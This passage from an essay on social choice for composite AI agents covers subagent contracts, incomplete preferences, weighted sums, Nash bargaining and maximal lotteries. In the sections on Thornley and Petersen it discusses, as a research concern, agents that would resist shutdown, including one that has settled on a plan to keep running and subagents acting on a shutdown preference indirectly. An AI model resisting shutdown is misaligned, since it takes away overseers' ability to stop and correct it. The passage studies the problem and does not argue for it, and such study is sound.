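Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that a unanimity committee does waste resources, because it passes up gains its members could get by signing a contract. Wentworth credits the AI researcher Nate Soares with the basic objection.

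Their example has two people, David and John, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits these choices. If a veto meant that two pizzas were equally good, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

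John and David could agree to give up these two vetoes before any offers arrive. John would sometimes lose by accepting anchovy and David would sometimes lose by giving it up, but together the changes turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni. The contract can still be a bad deal for David if there are many chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and few to swap mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract, choosing probabilities that keep the chance of ending up with anchovy the same.

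Suppose David and John start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four pizzas. The table shows their chances, out of 64, of ending up with each pizza.

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Both give them up | Random contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

If both give up their vetoes, both gain on average, but John gains seven times as much as David. Under the random contract, John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 2/3. This leaves the chance of anchovy at 9/64 and moves a probability of 3/64 from mushroom to pepperoni, and David and John gain equally.

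Once the subagents have signed the contract and made the random draw, their joint choices follow a more complete ranking than before. Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever an agent prefers B to A but can't rank C against either, such a contract can make all its subagents better off. The subagents therefore have a reason to keep signing contracts until no such gaps remain, and the agent then maximises a single utility function.

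### Whether the argument works for majority rule

The argument starts from preferences without cycles, so it doesn't apply directly to a majority relation. If A, B and C voted on the comparisons that the germaneness rule forbids, they would get the cycle back. They would need some other way to complete the agent's preferences, such as a weighted sum of their utilities.

D, E and F have the same incentive to sign a contract as in the pizza example. All three would gain from funding their projects together. The one-issue rule forbids this, but maximizing an equally weighted sum of utilities would lead to it.

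Lee and colleagues give another case in which subagents can all gain despite their conflict. Each subagent in a circle is nearly certain of one outcome but most values the one its neighbour is nearly certain of. Combining their probabilities gives each subagent a better chance of the outcome it wants.

A, B and C have no such opportunity at (1,1), because it lies inside the triangle formed by their ideal points and any change makes at least one of them worse off. If each subagent's loss is its squared distance from its ideal point, a weighted sum of their utilities is highest at the weighted average of their ideal points, which is (1,1) when A has a weight of 0.6 and B and C have 0.2 each. If the designer has them vote on the total and the difference instead, the result is (2.5,2.5), which corresponds to weights of 0 for A and 0.5 each for B and C. Choosing the issues therefore amounts to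 choosing weights, though the designer may not realise it.

However, these weights can change from one decision to the next. Suppose the subagents face a second decision in which A and B have swapped ideal points. The issue-by-issue median is still (1,1), but B now has the larger weight. The table gives the total squared distance over both decisions.

| Outcome in both decisions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
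| (1,1) | 11 | 11 | 18 |
| (1.8,1.2) | 9.56 | 9.56 | 16.96 |

All three subagents would do better with (1.8,1.2) both times, which is what a weighted sum chooses if A and B always have weights of 0.4 each and C has 0.2. The loss appears only when we add up the results of both decisions, and an agent that makes thousands of decisions will have many chances to lose in this way. So the case for contracts carries over to majority rule, even when every outcome is a reasonable compromise by itself.

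Majority rule also allows contracts that leave somebody out. David and John each had a veto, so a contract had to benefit both, whereas B and C need only each other's votes. If they can bind themselves permanently, they can agree to maximise the sum of their own utilities and ignore A. The resulting agent would have a single utility function and no cycles, but A would have been better off with the germaneness rule.

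### What the contract requires

Wentworth and Lorell list several assumptions, including that David and John agree about which offers are likely. The probability of 2/3 depended on all four pizzas being equally common, and two people with different forecasts might find no probability that suits both. They could still try to make up the difference with bets or insurance.

The subagents must also look ahead when they sign the contract, although they consider only one swap at a time when they trade. This combination is odd for two people but natural for an AI system whose designer or training process sets its preferences before it starts work. If the subagents also look ahead while trading, the value of a pizza depends on what they might later swap it for, and that value changes as time runs out or they learn more. The contract would then have to specify a policy for different circumstances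 instead of a fixed ranking.

Bargaining can also fail when each side has private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation cannot always trade when doing so would benefit both, unless somebody subsidises them or forces them to take part. Subagents can avoid this problem if their code is open to inspection, but those hidden inside a neural network may be unable to.

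The contract must also be binding. For a voting agent, the safest contract is one that every subagent signs and that later one-issue votes cannot undo, because if pairs of subagents could make binding promises, B and C could get around the germaneness rule.

### Incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the idea that agents must become utility maximisers to avoid waste. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that, despite frequent claims to the contrary, no theorem shows that an agent will choose a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility. This matters to Thornley in practice because an AI agent with no preference about when people shut it down would have no reason to use resources to prevent it, and such an agent needs incomplete preferences.

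Thornley replies to the pizza argument that David and John lose only because they veto swaps without looking ahead. If they know that they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they can follow a rule that rejects any series of trades when another available series is at least as good for both and better for one. They would then make both swaps without needing a contract. If they don't know about the later offer, they won't notice that they missed anything, so they will feel no pressure to change their preferences.

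Wentworth answered that real agents look ahead without knowing exactly which offers will come. Thornley handles this by treating the uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose David and John have mushroom, and think there is a probability r that accepting anchovy will lead to pepperoni. David prefers the gamble whatever r is. John expects a utility of 1 + 2r from it and gets 2 from mushroom, so he prefers it only if r is more than a half. If r is less than a half, keeping mushroom is not a mistake, because the gamble is worse for John on average.

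That deals with swaps one at a time, but the random contract improves on the vetoes over all three offers together. To match it, an agent has to compare whole plans covering every possible offer. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a rule for doing this. The agent discards every plan that is worse than another, chooses freely among the rest, and later refuses to accept anything worse than a plan it passed up. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

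One worry is that an agent that keeps making such choices will gradually rank everything and end up like a utility maximiser. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could equally well have chosen the water. If the agent discovers options it had never considered, some of its choices may become forced, but Petersen proves that some always remain open.

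A commenter on Petersen's essay objects that this merely moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent picks its plan, and that from then on the agent acts as though its preferences were complete. For shutdown, the commenter cares about what the agent does after choosing, because an agent that had settled on a plan to keep running might resist anyone who tried to stop it.

None of this helps an agent with a majority cycle, because Petersen's proofs require that no loop of preferences contain a strict preference, and the votes among (2,2), (2,1) and (1,1) form a loop that does. Voting also doesn't easily produce the gaps that Thornley wants. With an odd number of subagents, a majority will favor or oppose shutdown unless some of them are indifferent. A designer could forbid proposals about shutdown, but the majority would keep its preference and might act on it indirectly through votes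 on other issues.

### Weighted sums and the cake problem

John Harsanyi gave the main argument for weighted sums in 1955. Suppose that the composite agent and all its subagents maximise expected utility, and that the composite agent is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its subagents are. Harsanyi proved that the composite agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of its subagents' utilities. If the composite agent also prefers whatever benefits some subagents and harms none, the weights can all be positive.

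With equal weights and squared losses, A, B and C would choose (1.67,1.67). The order of proposals makes no difference, and no other outcome is better for all three. But the method depends on honest reports. If the agent averages the ideal points that its subagents report, A can claim an ideal point of (−5,−5) and get (0,0), its true ideal point. The same false report would not move the issue-by-issue median.

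Richard Ngo objects to weighted sums for another reason. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and want to merge into one agent. If the merged agent gives one of them more weight, that person gets all the cake. With equal weights, the agent doesn't care how it divides the cake, so the smallest bribe could persuade it to give everything to one of them. They could agree to toss a coin, but a utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would want to break the agreement.

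One reply is that Alice and Bob should at least reach the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither can do better without the other doing worse. Otherwise, both would gain from a different merger. When the frontier is curved, each point on it maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, so they can bargain over which point to choose and then adopt the corresponding weights. When they are dividing cake, the frontier is a straight line, and they may need a coin toss to decide which utility function the merged agent will have. Another reply is that people who truly value cake in proportion to its amount would not mind the toss, since a half chance of twice the cake is worth the same to them.

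If the losses of A, B and C are squared distances, their frontier is curved, so a weighted sum gives them a compromise and avoids the cake problem. They would still have to agree on the weights. Ngo's answer to the first reply is also about trust. Two people who share responsibilities will sometimes act inconsistently. They could avoid this if one of them made every decision with both their interests in mind, but few people would hand over that much power, because nothing would make the other person keep considering their interests. For the same reason, a subagent may prefer an inefficient vote to a weight in a formula that somebody else can edit.

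### Nash bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over a fallback. For D, E and F, with a fallback of (0,0,0), this gives (1/3,1/3,1/3), with a product of about 0.037. D's self-serving package of (0.56,0.22,0.22) would give a product of only about 0.027. Multiplying one subagent's utilities by ten doesn't change the choice, so nobody has to compare utilities between subagents.

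The outcome depends heavily on the fallback, however. If the fallback is (1,1), then A, B and C stay there, because no move benefits all three. If it is (4,4), they move to about (2.27,2.27). Whoever sets the fallback therefore has some of the power that an agenda setter has under majority rule. If the subagents bargain over each decision separately, they can also do worse over the decisions taken together, just as voters can. With (1,1) as the fallback in both of the decisions where A and B swap places, they would stay at (1,1) twice, although all three prefer (1.8,1.2).

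Under unanimity, the outcome similarly depends on where the agent starts and which offers arrive first. If David and John get anchovy first, they can leave it only for sausage, but from mushroom they can also move to pepperoni. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) finds that unanimity also makes a group more risk-averse than its members, since the least enthusiastic member decides each case.

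### Lotteries

If the majority relation has no winner, an agent can choose at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that, against any other lottery, an option drawn from it wins at least half the votes on average. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that such a lottery always exists, even when the group's preferences cycle. In Condorcet's example, it gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it.

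The result of the lottery has to be binding. No majority would pay to replace the equal lottery with a single option, but if the lottery selects A, subagents 2 and 3 will immediately pay to swap A for C.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that developers can train language models to approximate a maximal lottery. In Nash learning from human feedback, the model plays a game against a copy of itself, and the response that people would prefer wins. The solution is a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats. Nash learning avoids the problem Liu and colleagues found with reward models, which can't represent a majority cycle. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which changes the mixture.

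In these lotteries, an option can lose probability when it gains support. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C, and 55 percent prefer C to A. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 57 percent. If support for A over B rises to 70 percent and nothing else changes, A's probability falls to 44 percent, because this weakens B, which beats C, the only option that beats A. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, prove that Nash learning can have this defect exactly when the penalty is below a certain bound. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method that in effect learns one score per response, never has it. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also warns that a small shift in the population of voters can change the lottery considerably.

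Maximal lotteries don't account for how strongly subagents prefer one option to another. Suppose we add an option X to Condorcet's table and every subagent ranks it third, just above its last choice. Each original option beats X by two votes to one, so the lottery gives X zero probability and each original option one third. But if every subagent values its four options, from first to last, at 10, 9, 8 and 0, the lottery has an expected value of 6.33 for each subagent, and all three would prefer the certain 8 from X.

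Subagents can also gain by reporting false rankings. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that with three or more options, there is only one kind of lottery based on rankings in which no subagent can gain by lying and the result is never an option that everyone ranks below another. It draws a subagent at random, with fixed probabilities, and picks that subagent's favourite.

### The methods side by side

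The table compares the methods when subagents make decisions one at a time, except that the weighted sum keeps the same weights throughout.

| Method | Can it cycle? | Can everyone prefer something else? | Does honesty pay? | Who has agenda power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-issue majority votes | Not if preferences are separable | Yes, with three or more issues or over several decisions | Yes, for a lone subagent with separable preferences | Whoever defines the issues |
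| Weighted sum | No | No, if all weights are positive | No, exaggeration can pay | Whoever sets the weights |
| Nash bargaining | No, if the fallback is fixed | Not in one decision, but over several | No, exaggeration can pay | Whoever sets the fallback |
| Unanimity | No | Yes, if subagents don't look ahead | Mostly, but refusing a gain may win a better offer | Whoever orders the offers |
| Maximal lottery | Not if the draw is binding | Yes, because it ignores strength of preference | No, a false ranking can pay | Whoever lists the options |

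The weighted sum looks best in the second and last columns only if the agent knows its subagents' utilities. If developers have to learn a single score from pairwise choices, control over the list of options matters again. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard reward learning ranks responses by how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative, at least with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. In Condorcet's example, each option wins half the time. If somebody adds a near-copy of B that the subagents like just as much, A wins 56 percent of its comparisons, B and its copy win 50 percent, and C wins 44 percent. An orchestrator that wants A can get it by submitting B twice. A maximal lottery would split B's third between the two copies and leave A and C with a third each.

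If a designer can read each subagent's utilities from its code and fix the weights in advance, a weighted sum avoids both the cycle and the waste, so there is little reason to hold votes. This applies to the three evaluators that chose workers and testing hours if their scores are fixed, since the designer already has all 75 scores. The case for restricted voting is stronger when subagents can misreport what they want, or when nobody can say how much one subagent's loss should count against another's gain. Separately trained models that learn from the results of their votes are an example.
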